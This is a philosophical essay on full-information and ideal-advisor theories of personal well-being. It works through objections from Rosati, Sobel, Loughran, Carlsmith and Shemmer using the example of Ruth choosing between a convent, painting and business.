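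Loeb thinks Railton's theory does better. Railton's advisor asks what to want for the actual Ruth, who has never heard about the insects and will not feel sick. Even if the advisor cannot look at carmine herself, she may still want Ruth to paint. However, Loeb thinks Railton gains this advantage only by undermining his own internalism. Brandt's test describes a desire that Ruth herself would come to have, whereas Railton's describes the advisor's desire about Ruth, which might not move Ruth at all.

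A natural repair would be to count only changes in desire that the information gives a reason for. This is easy when the fact bears on something the person already wants, as in the bleach case. The nun's love of prayer is harder, because it was already unclear how to tell her insight from conditioning. To tell them apart, we would need a standard for what is worth loving, and Brandt wanted a value-free test precisely to avoid relying on one. The theorist who tried to list the correct traits for an advisor had the same problem.

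### Comparing lives without a neutral judge

People manage to compare lives that shaped them differently. A man who spent ten years as a soldier and then became a nurse can often say which suited him better. Plenty of people know that a love they have outgrown was bad for them, or that it was the best thing in their lives. It would be strange to dismiss everything they say because they cannot fully appreciate both lives at once. Line 1 of Rosati's argument therefore sets a higher standard than a useful comparison has to meet.

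But these people judge from their present standpoint. The nurse has a nurse's concerns, and someone who moved from nursing to the army might say the opposite. People also tend to leave lives that suited them badly, so those who have left a life are not a fair sample of those who have lived it. On the evidential reading, such testimony is still valuable, and an investigator can allow for its bias. On the constitutive reading, there must be a reason why the nurse's present standpoint should decide the matter, and his ability to make the comparison is not such a reason.

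One rich personality might also hold several of these sensibilities. Norlin thinks Rosati never demonstrates that an ideal advisor is impossible, and can only insist that trying to imagine one leads to vexing problems. The traits suited to different lives may conflict less than the table suggests. Fra Angelico, for example, was a Dominican friar and one of the great painters of the fifteenth century, and he painted frescoes for the friary where he lived. A version of Ruth who was devout, absorbed in her art and good with money would be unusual, but nothing obviously rules her out.

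This reply seriously weakens lines 3 and 4, because an advisor of this kind appreciates all three lives and has a personality with which to prefer one. But her personality combines its sensibilities in a particular proportion, and other versions of Ruth would combine them differently. An advisor who gives the three rows of the table equal weight wants Ruth to paint, while one who gives the nun's outlook three times the weight of either of the others prefers the convent, as in the reweighted totals. The advisor therefore has a standpoint, but a theory that makes her wants decisive has to explain why it is the right one.

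Loughran thinks that agreement can sometimes make this unnecessary. He says there are at least two routes to full information about any two ways of life. A person can grow up in one and then learn the other thoroughly enough that it becomes what Alasdair MacIntyre calls a second first language, or can do it in the opposite order. The two routes may or may not produce different wants. If devout women who learn to see as painters go on to choose painting, and women who took the opposite route also choose it, the choice doesn't depend on the starting point. Loughran argues that a way of life has a claim to be better for people if its own members stay with it once informed and informed members of its rivals adopt it. People from both sides would then have reached rational agreement "without neutrality of standards".

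A casino also draws people away from other pursuits more easily than it loses them to those pursuits. Loughran can answer that he expects persuasion to work by explaining problems that the rival's own members recognise, which slot machines don't do. He admits that his approach has another limit, since a mature Christian could probably never become fluent in a way of life whose secret ritual required human sacrifice. For such pairs, he replaces the single judge with the experiences of different people and a theory of human nature. He points out that nobody can both burn to death and freeze to death, yet people know enough about human bodies to say that the same person could have died either way. Predicting how Ruth would respond to a life she could never enter would take an equally good theory of human motivation, which nobody has.

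Loughran also suggests comparing options in pairs, so that no one needs to know all of them at once. A person's good is then whatever they would choose over each alternative if they fully knew both options. But the judge may differ from pair to pair. Suppose that the Ruth who understands both prayer and painting prefers the convent, the one who understands painting and business prefers painting, and the one who understands business and prayer prefers business. Each life then loses to one of the others, so none qualifies as Ruth's good.

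A defender might accept that result and say that there is no fact about which of the three lives is best for Ruth. Many ordinary concepts have unclear boundaries. For example, no exact number of hairs separates bald men from the rest. An account of well-being that precisely ranked every possible life might be less believable for that reason. The lack of a best life also doesn't mean that the three are equally good. If they were exactly equal, a slightly warmer studio would make painting the best. But in the table, if the nun and the shipowner each gave painting an extra point, the nun would still prefer the convent and the shipowner would still prefer business.

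The reply also leaves many comparisons determinate. If all three selves gave thirty years in prison a score of 0, they would agree that each of the three lives was better for Ruth than prison, so we would not need to decide whose scores to use. But the agreement depends on who is judging. Ruth could also become someone who has spent so long in prison that she dreads leaving, and this self may rate prison above any life outside. Counting her scores would make even this comparison indeterminate. A defender who excludes them has to explain why, and the obvious explanation, that prison has damaged her, already assumes a view about what is good for people.

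## When the informed self is a stranger to the actual person

Suppose Ruth's advisor does have a single standpoint from which to judge all three lives, and she wants Ruth to enter the convent. Ruth is twenty-two, finds prayer dull, and would rather paint. She could reject the advice by saying that the advisor is somebody else. She could accept that the advisor is a version of herself and still not care what this version wants. She could care, ask for the reasons, and find that she cannot follow them. Or she could suspect that an advisor so superior to her must despise her life and will therefore advise her badly.

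All of these complaints are about alienation. They share the intuition, as Noggle puts it, that the goals by which we judge the success of someone's life must not be "completely alien" to that person's own. But the complaints have different premises, and answering one usually does not answer the rest.

### Whether the advisor is still Ruth

The complaint about identity is the easiest to state:

1. What is good for Ruth depends on what Ruth herself would want.
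2. Nobody could take in full information about all of Ruth's possible lives and still be Ruth.
3. So what a fully informed being would want does not determine what is good for Ruth.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks we badly understate the change if we picture the advisor as an ordinary person who has read and travelled more than Ruth. Line 2 does look too strong on that picture, but a being with full information would need far more memory than any human has, and could represent things no human can. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whom he calls galaxy Joe, and compares the change to becoming a kind of god. The change from Ruth to her advisor, who has 180 years of memories, is much smaller.

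Carlsmith doubts, though, that the loss of identity would matter much. A theorist could replace line 1 with a weaker requirement, that the advisor be psychologically continuous with Ruth. Roughly, this means that a chain of memories, intentions and traits leads from Ruth to the advisor, with each stage growing out of the one before. Such a chain can exist even if the advisor is no longer Ruth. People already think about their own futures somewhat like this. At seventy Ruth may have few of her present beliefs and tastes, but that alone would be an odd reason for her to ignore the seventy-year-old's opinion of how her life went.

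Continuity alone does not give an advisor authority, however. Carlsmith asks what a dog would value if it had full information. We can imagine raising a dog's intelligence gradually until it understood everything, with each stage continuous with the last. An owner deciding whether to put down an old dog would still hesitate to treat this being's wishes as the final word on what the dog values. Carlsmith wonders what makes the human case different.

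One answer is that Ruth, unlike the dog, already suspects that some of her wants rest on ignorance and hopes a better-informed self would know better. That gives her a reason to listen to the advisor, but the reason comes from her own attitudes and would disappear if she stopped caring what a better-informed self would want.

The identity objection is a problem only for the constitutive reading. On the evidential reading, the advisor doesn't have to be Ruth, because people get useful advice about their own good from other people, such as doctors and older sisters.

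### Whether the verdict can leave Ruth cold

Railton himself holds that what is intrinsically valuable for someone must have a connection with what they would find to some degree "compelling or attractive", at least if they were rational and aware. Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, argues that full-information accounts violate this kind of demand. From Norlin's summary, her reasoning comes to this:

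1. Something can be good for a person only if it connects with what that person cares about.
2. To understand a person's options fully, an advisor may need emotional capacities that the person lacks.
3. An advisor with those capacities may want things for the person that leave the person cold, and the person may not care what the advisor wants.
4. So an advisor can want something for a person that is not good for that person.

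Her example is a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. To understand how this affects them, the advisor has to empathise with them, and may then want the woman to be gentler. But if the woman lacks empathy, the advisor's wish may not move her. In Norlin's summary, she has no more reason to act on it than someone who hates chocolate has to order chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-obsessed self wants her to.

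Norlin says it is an empirical question whether real people would care what their advisors wanted for them. The answer probably depends on what the advisor has learned. If the woman's friends are about to stop inviting her to dinner, the advisor knows something that already matters to the woman, and the comparison with chocolate is unfair. If the friends instead hide their hurt and keep inviting her, the advisor differs from the woman mainly in minding that hurt. Gentleness might still be morally better, but the question is whether it would be better for the woman, and here the comparison with chocolate is much fairer.

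Murphy likens Rosati's complaint to a question that Ronald Dworkin and others have asked about Rawls's theory of justice. Rawls imagines people agreeing on principles without knowing their own place in society, and his critics ask why an agreement that nobody actually made should bind real people. A desire that nobody actually has seems to raise the same question. The parallel is imperfect, though, because a contract binds people because they made it, whereas good advice can deserve attention even if nobody asked for it. On the evidential reading, a defender can say that the advice is good because it is accurate, but on the constitutive reading there is nothing for it to be accurate about. Its authority must then come from something else, and the obvious candidate is Ruth's own concern for it.

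Railton's qualification, "at least if he were rational and aware", could mean that the advisor, who is Ruth when fully rational and aware, must find the convent attractive for Ruth. The account would then meet the demand automatically, because the advisor wants whatever she recommends. But the demand would not protect Ruth from a verdict foreign to her, since even a completely remade Ruth would want what she recommended. For the demand to exclude anything, Ruth must be able to respond in something like her present condition. Loeb had this in mind when he argued that Railton undermined his own internalism by moving to advice.

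#### Rosati's two tiers

In 1996 Rosati proposed a form of internalism that involves both selves. Applied to Ruth, it allows something to be good for her only if it meets two conditions:

- A suitably idealised version of Ruth would care about it for the actual Ruth.
- The actual Ruth, in ordinary conditions, would care about what a version of herself idealised in that way would want for her.

According to Norlin, Rosati's 1995 article describes a person in "ordinary optimal conditions" as free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. These conditions are undemanding, and Ruth would meet them on a quiet afternoon after making sensible enquiries.

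The second condition does not require Ruth to like the idea of the convent. She may find prayer dull and still care that a self who had known both lives would choose the convent for her. She would presumably not care what she would want after a course of hypnosis, so her hypnotised self's wishes would fail the condition. The proposal thus lets the actual person reject an idealisation that means nothing to her, without making her present tastes decisive.

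Sarch (2010), in *Internalism about a person's good*, agrees that this two-tier version best captures the intuition behind internalism, but argues that it is false because no substantive theory of well-being is consistent with it. To see how a conflict could arise, suppose that Otto is calm and sensibly informed, but has no interest in what any idealised self would want for him. No idealisation can then meet the second condition, so nothing can be good for Otto. But a hedonist, who identifies a person's good with pleasure, will say that Otto's evening bath is good for him because he enjoys it. A theorist who identifies a person's good with getting what one wants will agree, because Otto wants the bath. A defender of the two-tier version has to deny that the bath is good for Otto, or else deny that someone so calm and informed could lack this interest.

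Sarch also rejects all five of Rosati's arguments for internalism. If he is right, her objection to full-information accounts loses its first premise. That would not clearly vindicate the accounts, because their appeal depends partly on the intuition behind internalism.

#### Changes that a person would welcome

Beaulieu accepts more of Rosati's starting point but denies that information estranges people from their advisors in any damaging way. His proposal to count personal ideals among a person's motives also helps answer this objection. The blunt woman may have the ideal of being a good friend. If so, her advisor's wish that she be gentler fits something she already cares about, even though she cannot feel her friends' hurt. Likewise, Ruth may want to be the kind of person who does not turn down a life out of ignorance.

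Rosati also worries that once an advisor is fully informed, her motives may differ from the person's own. Beaulieu replies that the changes are beneficial. *Against utilitarianism*, a post by the pseudonymous writer Gwern about Sobel's article, lists this among several replies to the critics. It also lists a 2006 thesis in which Anton Tupa argues that idealised versions of a person can satisfy Rosati's internalism.

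Beaulieu's reply is plausible for many changes, because people are generally glad to lose a desire that rested on a mistake. But it is hard to see what "beneficial" could mean on the constitutive reading. Suppose information turns Ruth's advisor from a lover of painting into a lover of prayer. Beaulieu cannot show that this change is good for Ruth by citing the advisor's approval, because the advisor's authority is in dispute. He also cannot cite Ruth's good, because the advisor's wants are supposed to determine it. He could say that Ruth's present ideals favour the change. That would answer Rosati in Ruth's case, but not in the case of a woman who is content to be blunt and has no ideals of friendship.

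#### Caring about a life once one is in it

Hawkins offers a different way to keep the connection between a person's good and what they care about. She distinguishes goods that a person has now from goods that they could have, and applies internalism only to the first. Her example is Samia, who writes for a newspaper only to earn a living. Samia gets no pleasure from writing, doesn't think it important, and is left depressed and drained by it. It is very hard to believe that writing is good in itself for Samia as she now is.

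Hawkins concludes that something can be good in itself for a person at a given time only if they respond positively to it then or have a continuing positive attitude to it, such as valuing a friendship. Something they are unaware of can be good for them in this way only if they would have responded positively had they known. Her condition does not require the person to have found the thing attractive beforehand. She points out that goods that would come only after a great change are the hardest to see, and that the best choice for someone may be one they do not recognise as good at all.

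On this view, whether convent life would engage Ruth once she was leading it matters far more than her boredom with prayer at twenty-two. This seems right about many ordinary cases, such as the reluctant pupil who ends up loving the violin. It also explains why Samia's case is much clearer than Ruth's, since Samia has tried the life in question and Ruth has not.

However, Hawkins states only a necessary condition. Ruth's happiness as a nun would not prove that the convent was best for her, because she would also be happy as a painter. It also would not show whether she had come to see something worth loving or had simply adapted. The response that counts is Ruth's own as a nun, rather than an advisor's wish for her. An advisor might predict that response very well, but her prediction would only be evidence of what is good for Ruth. Rosati's complaint is therefore most damaging to theorists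 who agree with Railton that a person's good must be able to engage them, but who also want the advisor's wishes to help define that good.

### Reasons that the person cannot follow

In Carlsmith's story, Galaxy Joe shows the human Joe an ideal world. It consists of intricate patterns of light bouncing between microscopic mirrored machines, which compute something Joe has no concept of. Galaxy Joe admits he cannot explain the appeal. He says it is a little like happiness, tries comparing it to abstract jazz, and thinks the closest short answer to whether it is conscious is no. Joe can create this world or a world of happy puppies playing in the grass. Galaxy Joe tells him choosing the puppies would be a dreadful mistake.

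Joe's difficulty differs from the blunt woman's, because he may care very much about what his informed self wants. He would also agree with galaxy Joe if he went through the same process. But from where he stands he cannot tell whether galaxy Joe has seen something precious or has gone badly wrong along the way. The complaint, stated for people in general, would be this:

1. A verdict can settle what is good for a person only if that person could understand what is supposed to be good about the thing recommended.
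2. A fully informed self may have reasons that involve concepts the person cannot grasp.
3. So a fully informed self's verdict may not settle what is good for the person.

Line 1 is too demanding, since strangeness alone does not show error. A girl of five who met her adult self might find her baffling. The woman pays to sit through two-hour string quartet concerts and would rather spend an evening alone than go to a party with cake. If she tried to explain how good it can be to have been married to someone for twenty years, she might have to compare it to having a best friend, which would explain little. The girl's bafflement is no evidence that the woman is wrong about what will make the girl's life go well.

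But plenty of adults would also have baffled their five-year-old selves because something went wrong as they grew up. A girl who grows up to join a cult may become just as hard for the child to understand, and just as certain that she has found what matters. The child can't tell the two women apart by how strange they seem or how sure they are.

Adults, too, often defer to people whose reasons they cannot follow. A patient who knows no chemistry takes a drug because other patients have recovered, and their recovery does not depend on what the doctor wants. Joe has no such independent evidence for trusting galaxy Joe. He could test galaxy Joe's predictions about mirrors and light and find them all correct without learning whether the world of mirrors is worth having.

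#### A novel that turns its readers into egoists

Carlsmith raises the same question with a more ordinary case that involves no incomprehensible concepts. An altruist learns that a certain novel regularly turns its readers into egoists, and that it would do the same to her. The book contains no falsehoods or outright errors of logic. She could regard it as brainwashing, or as showing her a more compelling way to live. She can predict that she would take the second view after reading it, but this doesn't tell her which view is right.

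On the evidential reading, the novel has improved her judgement if egoism would make her life go better for her and corrupted it if not, even if it is hard to find out which. She could look at whether the novel's readers became happier and how their friendships and marriages turned out. This evidence might mislead her, but it could also count against what the readers now believe.

The constitutive reading, on which her good is whatever she would want with full information, offers nothing comparable. If a theorist counts the effect of reading the novel as part of full information, her informed self is an egoist, and an egoist's life is good for her. If the theorist leaves it out, her informed self may remain an altruist, in which case an altruist's life is good for her. We could say that one of these selves was enlightened and the other misled only if some fact about her good did not depend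 on either of them, and the constitutive reading rules out such a fact. Similarly, Enoch's watch could not run fast if its reading determined the time.

Several versions of the account require the informed self to imagine each life vividly as well as to know the facts about it. A good novel about an egoist is one way to do that, so on these versions it is relevant even if, as a defender might object, it adds no information because its events never happened. Excluding the novel because it changes the reader's values would be arbitrary unless the theorist also excluded everything else that does so, including much of what Ruth would learn from twenty years in the convent.

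Another test is whether the method of persuasion would have worked whatever its content. If an orator could convince his listeners of anything, even that two and two make five, their agreement counts for little. Carlsmith finds this test attractive but too narrow. The egoist novel passes it because the novel's effect depends on what it says. The test also casts doubt on attachments that few people would attribute to brainwashing. Someone who loves the town where they grew up would probably have loved a different town if they had grown up there. Besides, the usual reason for distrusting the orator is that his success doesn't depend on whether his claims are true, and on the constitutive reading there is no independent truth about a person's good for persuasion to depend on.

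Carlsmith adds a case in which people spend time in machines that induce bliss and come to regard this as the highest good. The pleasure is far stronger than that of travel, food or love, but acts on their brains in much the same way. So a theorist who disqualifies the machine because it rewards people for using it may have to disqualify love as well.

Asking the changed person doesn't help either. The new egoist will probably be grateful for the novel, because she now thinks it taught her how to live. But a process powerful enough to give someone any values could also make them approve of the process. We could instead ask the altruist beforehand what she wants to read. The novel would not yet have affected her answer, but this approach would also let people protect their mistakes by refusing to look at evidence.

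The remaining defence, with which Carlsmith has some sympathy, is that a fully informed person already knows all the facts, so no undiscovered fact could show their values to be wrong. If that person is an egoist, perhaps there is nothing more to say. This position is consistent, and it may be the most honest form of the constitutive reading. But it gives the altruist no reason to regard the egoist as an authority on her good, since no undiscovered fact supports the egoist's values either.

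### An advisor who despises the life she judges

Sobel's last objection is that an advisor could understand the actual person perfectly well and still look down on her life. As Muehlhauser and crazy88 report it, an advisor who has experienced a kind of perfection might think her actual counterpart so limited that she would be better off dead. Sobel compares this to how people might be unable to judge their own lives fairly after an accident that caused severe mental damage, because life would be so much harder than before.

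The objection is that the advisor's judgement may reflect how far the person's life falls below the advisor's own, rather than how well that life goes for the person living it. Recommending death is not in itself a mistake, since death may sometimes be better for a person than going on. Suppose that a life scoring below 0 is not worth living, and that Ruth would score 60 as a painter and 50 as a nun. If her advisor's own life scores 10,000, the advisor would lose at least 9,940 points by becoming Ruth, and might well prefer death to that loss. But Ruth has never had those points, so she does not lose them by living as a painter.

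Hawkins distinguishes two senses of "a good life" that help explain what has gone wrong. A life is good in the first sense if the good in it outweighs the bad, even slightly. It is good in the second sense only if it meets a high standard, so that it is a life to aspire to. An advisor with godlike powers may have a standard that no human life could meet. Ruth's life would then fail that standard whether or not it is good in the first sense, which is the sense that matters when the alternative is death.

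Railton's formula makes this distortion more likely. A+ has a stake in the answer because he must imagine himself in A's place, but this also makes him contemplate his own decline. Someone who is about to lose nearly all his knowledge and most of his powers of thought may not be a good judge of how pleasant life is for people who never had them.

Gwern dismisses the worry as an obvious anthropomorphism. Dread of losing one's powers is a human reaction, and a sufficiently powerful reasoner might know exactly how limited Ruth is without feeling contempt for her. This is a good reply on the evidential reading, because an investigator can choose a calm advisor or correct for the bias of a haughty one. It is weaker on the constitutive reading, where the advisor's wants count because she is a version of Ruth. If Ruth has a horror of decline, her advisor may have one too, and a theorist who removes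 it has to explain why only this trait should be removed. If the horror remains and the advisor wishes Ruth dead, the account implies that death is good for Ruth, even though she is enjoying her life.

#### Judging a disability from outside

People make a similar judgement when they imagine living with a serious disability. Those who have one often rate their lives considerably higher than others expect. An outsider who imagines losing the use of their legs may think first of the stairs at home and the sport they would have to give up. Someone who has used a wheelchair for ten years may spend most of the day thinking about work, their children or dinner. The outsider is judging the loss, which is only one part of the life that the wheelchair user is judging.

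This supports Sobel's suspicion that the contrast between two lives can distort a judgement about one of them. But a high rating does not prove the outsider wrong. After an injury, people may lower their expectations and call a life good that they would once have called tolerable. They may also be right that they are happy and still have lost something valuable. In Sobel's analogy the accident damages the mind, which makes the injured person's report harder to rely on. A man who can no longer follow a conversation may be content partly because he has forgotten what conversation was like.

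An ideal advisor also differs from the outsider in knowing what the life is like. A closer human parallel would be someone who lived with a disability for years and then recovered. She would remember ordinary days as well as the difficulty of climbing stairs. If she still rated that life much lower than she had while living it, ignorance could not explain the difference. It might come from contrast with her present life, or from a better understanding of what she had been missing. We would again need some standard for her good besides her present opinion to decide between these explanations.

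#### Asking the advisor only for a ranking

A defender could avoid much of this problem by asking the advisor only to rank Ruth's possible lives, not to say whether any of them is worth living. Even if the advisor thinks little of them all, she can still rank a life worth 60 above one worth 50. That would be enough for Ruth to choose a career, but not for a patient to decide whether to accept life-sustaining treatment.

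Even the ranking could reflect the advisor's superiority. If the labourer's informed self, who has discovered the joy of proving theorems, finds every life without mathematics contemptible, he may rank a frustrating life as a failed mathematician above a happy one as a carpenter, because the first at least resembles his own. Ruth's advisor might favour whichever of the three lives contains the most thought, whether or not Ruth enjoys thinking. An advisor who knew only somewhat more than Ruth would have less reason to see Ruth's life as a fall, and Ruth could follow her reasons more easily, but that advisor would no longer have full information.

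## Accounts that ask for less than full information

Philosophers turned to full information to deal with cases like the bleach and the untasted pineapple, but neither case requires an advisor with 180 years of memories. A natural response to the critics is therefore to require less information, and the least demanding theory requires no idealization.

### Counting only what people actually want

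Murphy (1999), in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, defends the simple view that a person's good consists in getting what they actually want, a view most desire theorists had abandoned. Sobel's and Rosati's arguments, if correct, threaten every theory that adds an information requirement, so it matters whether the requirement was needed. Theorists usually add it to deal with desires that rest on false beliefs. Murphy argues that the simple theory has a principled way to handle such desires, and that a desire's origin in a false belief is no reason to discount its fulfilment.

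Heathwood (2014) notes in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* that Murphy also denies that there are any instrumental desires. This suggests an answer to the bleach case. The man wants to quench his thirst and falsely believes that the glass will do it. He reaches for the glass because of that desire and belief, without any further desire to drink what is in it. Drinking the bleach fulfils no desire of his, so the simple theory does not count it as good for him.

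A theorist who accepts instrumental desires can get the same result by counting only what people want for its own sake. In Heathwood's example, a woman wants snow in the mountains purely for a skiing trip. If she cancels the trip and it snows anyway, she is no better off. But he points out that the restriction can exclude too much. A father who wants to see A's on his son's report card seems to benefit when they arrive, even if he wants them only for what they will lead to.

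Neither move helps when someone wants a harmful thing for its own sake. Heathwood imagines craving a slice of cherry pie without knowing that he has become severely allergic to cherries. He replies that eating the pie can be good in itself and still be bad all things considered. Suppose the craving has a strength of 8, and eating the pie frustrates a desire to go hiking (5) and a desire not to feel sick (9). He gains 8 and loses 14. This defence holds even if he would still crave the pie after learning about the allergy. In the doomed marriage to the high-school sweetheart, the bride likewise gets something she wanted, but years of frustration outweigh it.

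The simple theory has no advisor who could lose her standpoint, go mad or despise Ruth. It also avoids an awkward result about acquired tastes. James Griffin, whom Heathwood quotes, says that nobody would do him a favour by giving him caviar now, even if he would love it after training his palate. A theory on which his good is whatever his informed self would want for itself implies that the caviar would be good for him now.

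The pineapple case is harder, because the person has no desire for pineapple. A defender can say that the person will want the taste once it is in their mouth. Heathwood describes a theory of pleasure on which enjoying an experience is wanting to be having it. On this theory, eating the pineapple fulfils a desire, though the desire did not exist beforehand.

The same answer works less well when Ruth has to choose a life. Heathwood distinguishes two ways to apply a desire theory to a whole life. One is to ask which life the person most wants to lead, which leaves Ruth with her preferences at twenty-two and whatever ignorance they rest on. The other is to add up the fulfilled and frustrated desires within each life. Nobody then has to appreciate all three lives, because each is judged by its own desires. But the sum needs a common scale for the desires of the nun, the painter and the shipowner,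 and their conflicting ratings already lacked one. It also favours any life that produces strong desires and fulfils them easily, so it could rank the life of an addict with a reliable supply very highly.

### Knowing the thing desired

Sobel defends idealization but gives information a narrower role. On his version, something is good for a person if they would want it with an accurate understanding of what it would be like. He argues that someone who wants a thing because they picture it wrongly wants, in a sense, what they falsely imagine rather than the thing as it is. A desire that would persist with an accurate picture is more truly a desire for its object. A subjectivist can therefore prefer informed desires without assuming any independent fact about what is good.

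An accurate picture doesn't require every truth. Sobel notes that Bernard Williams required only that the person have no false beliefs, and David Lewis only that their powers of imagination be completely accurate. This may help with the case of carmine, the pigment made from crushed insects. If Ruth would never learn where carmine comes from, her life as a painter would include no disgust at it, and neither would an accurate forecast of how that life would feel. Her advisor could then leave the fact out for a reason other than its unwelcome effect.

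Sobel also has a good answer to one complaint about alienation. David Enoch holds that subjectivists should start from actual desires, because only these connect a person with their good in a way that is not alien to them. Sobel replies that visitors to a town ask the locals where to eat, and it would be odd to refuse to ask because the resulting desires might be alien. People don't usually feel alienated from the desires they would have if they knew more. They can also feel alienated from desires they actually have, as a smoker might from a craving, and Enoch's starting point would give those desires authority too.

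But unlike a restaurant tip, twenty years in a convent would change Ruth's character. Asking for less information also doesn't remove the difficulty about conflicting experiences, because Sobel still requires knowledge of what each option would be like, which is the source of that difficulty. He acknowledges that objections of this kind still stand, though he considers informed-desire accounts the most plausible available.

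The concession matters because he also says that an idealization loses its rationale to the extent that it cannot provide an accurate forecast. An advisor who half understands the convent is easier to imagine than one who understands it fully, but by Sobel's argument the first advisor's desires have less authority. His argument also concerns one option at a time. It implies that Ruth has a reason to picture the convent accurately when she considers entering it, and painting accurately when she considers that, but it includes no account of how to hold both pictures in mind and prefer one.

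### Advice that the person could accept

Another way to ask for less is to limit what the advisor may recommend. Shemmer arrives at such a limit by asking what Railton's informed self wants the actual person to want. He requires an answer that makes the informed self's wishes reasonable, gives a definite verdict, and respects the person's autonomy at least minimally. The last requirement excludes advice that the person could not reasonably accept, even in principle.

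His example is a man about to drink what he takes to be gin. The glass holds bitter lemonade, which he dislikes. Shemmer tries four readings of what the informed self might want:

1. *The man simply stops wanting the drink.* He still believes that it is gin, so the desire would vanish for no reason he could see. Shemmer thinks it would be crazy to wish that on anyone.
2. *The man stops wanting it, on the assumption that he knows everything the informed self knows.* This treats the two of them as identical, and the uneducated labourer is again advised to take up theorems.
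3. *The man stops wanting it once he learns that his informed self wishes him to.* This gives the change a cause that he can understand, but the informed self still has no standard for deciding what to wish.
4. *The man stops wanting it on learning of the wish, and it would be rational for him to do so.* Either he or someone he has reason to trust must be able to understand the justification.

Shemmer finds only the fourth reading coherent, and says in a note that it can avoid Sobel's and Rosati's objections. He does not explain how, but it is probably because the advice now rests on what the person already wants and on information that others could check, so no one has to combine the nun's outlook with the shipowner's. Ruth's advisor can warn her that the order is about to close, but cannot recommend the convent on the grounds that she would come to love prayer, since nothing she now wants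 makes that a reason.

According to Shemmer, this restriction conflicts with ordinary judgements about well-being. He imagines going to the latest Bond film because he is in the mood for an action movie. It is a good action movie, but watching it makes him wish for something subtler. We would naturally say that a drama would have been better for him. But the only fact against the film is his informed self's reaction to it, and no information available beforehand would have made it rational for him to change his mind. Shemmer's second example is a man full of hatred for homosexuals. His informed self has lost the prejudice after two weeks on an island with a gay companion, and now sees how much happiness it had taken from him. The prejudiced man would conclude that his informed self had been bewitched, so on the fourth reading, giving up the prejudice is not part of his good.

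The film example is less decisive than it looks, because most people who go to the cinema want to enjoy themselves. "You won't enjoy it" therefore seems to be advice about how to get something they already want. Shemmer replies that a desire theory was meant to explain what pleasure is, and would be circular if it relied on pleasure here. A theorist could give up explaining pleasure and treat enjoyment as one more thing that people want.

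Shemmer's second reason for excluding such advice is that no one can verify that the informed self's delight feels the same as the delight the person remembers. But people rely on weaker evidence than that. If an informed self had correctly predicted a man's reaction to nineteen films, the man would have good reason to believe the prediction about the twentieth. Such a record would not help the prejudiced man much if he refused to look at it, and Ruth cannot get one, because she will choose a life only once.

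Shemmer leaves open whether to reject the theory or revise the judgements. Revising them would mean accepting that a person's good depends on their present desires, or on desires they have good reason to acquire given their present desires and public information.

### Letting Ruth choose whom to trust

A more recent proposal keeps the idealization and accepts that it may produce many ideal selves for one person. With full information and consistent reasoning, someone who cares intensely about the environment could become a marine biologist, an investor in green technology or a saboteur of power stations. None of these ideal selves has made a mistake.

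Preferring the self who has changed least may not settle the choice, because one self may keep more of Ruth's desires while another keeps her strongest ones. It also makes Ruth's present outlook the standard, which is strange if the reason for idealizing was that that outlook might be mistaken.

In a democratic version of the proposal, the ideal selves vote. Ruth as a nun, as a painter and as a shipowner each put their own life first, so a simple vote is a three-way tie. Suppose instead that each self gives 2 points to her first choice, 1 to her second and 0 to her third. In the earlier ratings, the nun and the shipowner rank painting second, and the painter ranks business second. Painting gets 4 points, business 3 and the convent 2. The method uses only rankings, so nobody has to compare the strength of the nun's feelings with the shipowner's.

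Someone has to decide how many selves vote, though. If Ruth could become any of four slightly different nuns with the same ranking, the convent would beat painting by 8 points to 7. Ruth may also see no reason to care about the result. The painter votes for painting because she loves it, while the nun only dislikes it less than business, so adding up their votes doesn't give Ruth a shared reason to paint.

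The alternative is to treat an ideal self as a trustee. Ruth should follow the advice of the ideal self she would choose to become if she were aware of all her ideal selves. Once chosen, the trustee uses her own judgement about Ruth's interests rather than just carrying out Ruth's present wishes. Ruth also cannot switch trustees at will. If she picks the painter and then starts living by the shipowner's advice, she has made a mistake unless some ideal self who takes her earlier commitment into account would recommend the change.

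This reduces the alienation, because the advisor's authority comes from Ruth herself. No ideal self has to compare all three lives impartially, either. But now Ruth has to compare the ideal selves, and no actual person could be aware of them all. Even if she could, she would judge them with the tastes she has at twenty-two. If she finds prayer dull, she may never seriously consider the nun. So Rosati's worry that a person with one set of traits misjudges lives suited to another now applies to Ruth's own choice.

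A defender can answer that Ruth cannot go badly wrong, since every candidate is fully informed and consistent. That is true only if information and consistency are all that matter in a trustee. A saboteur could be as consistent as a biologist, and if Ruth's choice gives a trustee authority, even the saboteur could not be a bad trustee for her to choose.

### Who picks the procedure

Any account that keeps an idealized self has to specify how the idealization works, and this leads to a dilemma. If Ruth's actual attitudes fix the procedure, those attitudes become infallible. Suppose she trusts long, solitary reflection, but it would end her love for her sister. Ruth might reasonably take this as a sign that too much solitude harms her judgement. She can't do so under this account, because her trust in solitude is the standard for correcting everything else. It is hard to see why her views about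 reflection should be infallible when her views about marriage, work and prayer are not.

If Ruth's idealized attitudes determine the procedure, we need to know how to idealize them. Answering "in the way she would choose if she were idealized" is circular, like telling a club to choose its voting system by holding a vote under the best system. The weaker requirement that a procedure produce a self who approves of it is too easy to meet. The egoist, for example, was grateful for the novel that converted her.

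Adding more checks does not obviously help. Even if ten copies of Ruth spent a thousand years examining each step of the procedure, a hundred copies might find a mistake the ten had missed, so someone would have to choose where to stop.

The dilemma is least serious where the procedures agree. If every remotely plausible way of informing Ruth leads her to reject a life of eating bricks, she can reject it without knowing which procedure is best. Where the procedures disagree, a subjectivist can accept that Ruth is partly deciding who to be, and that her decision does not have to match an answer that already exists. This response fits the trustee proposal, but it helps Ruth less if she wants to know, before deciding, which life would be good for her.

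### Treating the verdict as evidence

On the evidential reading, an advisor can be biased, ignorant of some lives, or quite unlike Ruth, and still be worth consulting.

Suppose an advisor has lived as a nun and is partial to the convent. If the convent is better for Ruth than painting, she recommends it 90 per cent of the time. If painting is better, she still recommends the convent 60 per cent of the time. Ruth starts out thinking the two equally likely to be better. When the advisor recommends the convent, the probability that it is better rises only from 50 to 60 per cent (0.9 ÷ 1.5). When she recommends painting, the probability that painting is better rises to 80 per cent (0.4 ÷ 0.5), because she rarely recommends painting when the convent is better. Her advice is therefore useful despite her bias, and it is stronger evidence when it goes against that bias. Similarly, an advisor who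 has never worked in business could still help Ruth choose between the convent and painting.

It also matters less who designed the procedure. Ruth can consult several advisors who became informed in different ways without treating any one's advice as final, and she can reject a procedure that has misled other people.

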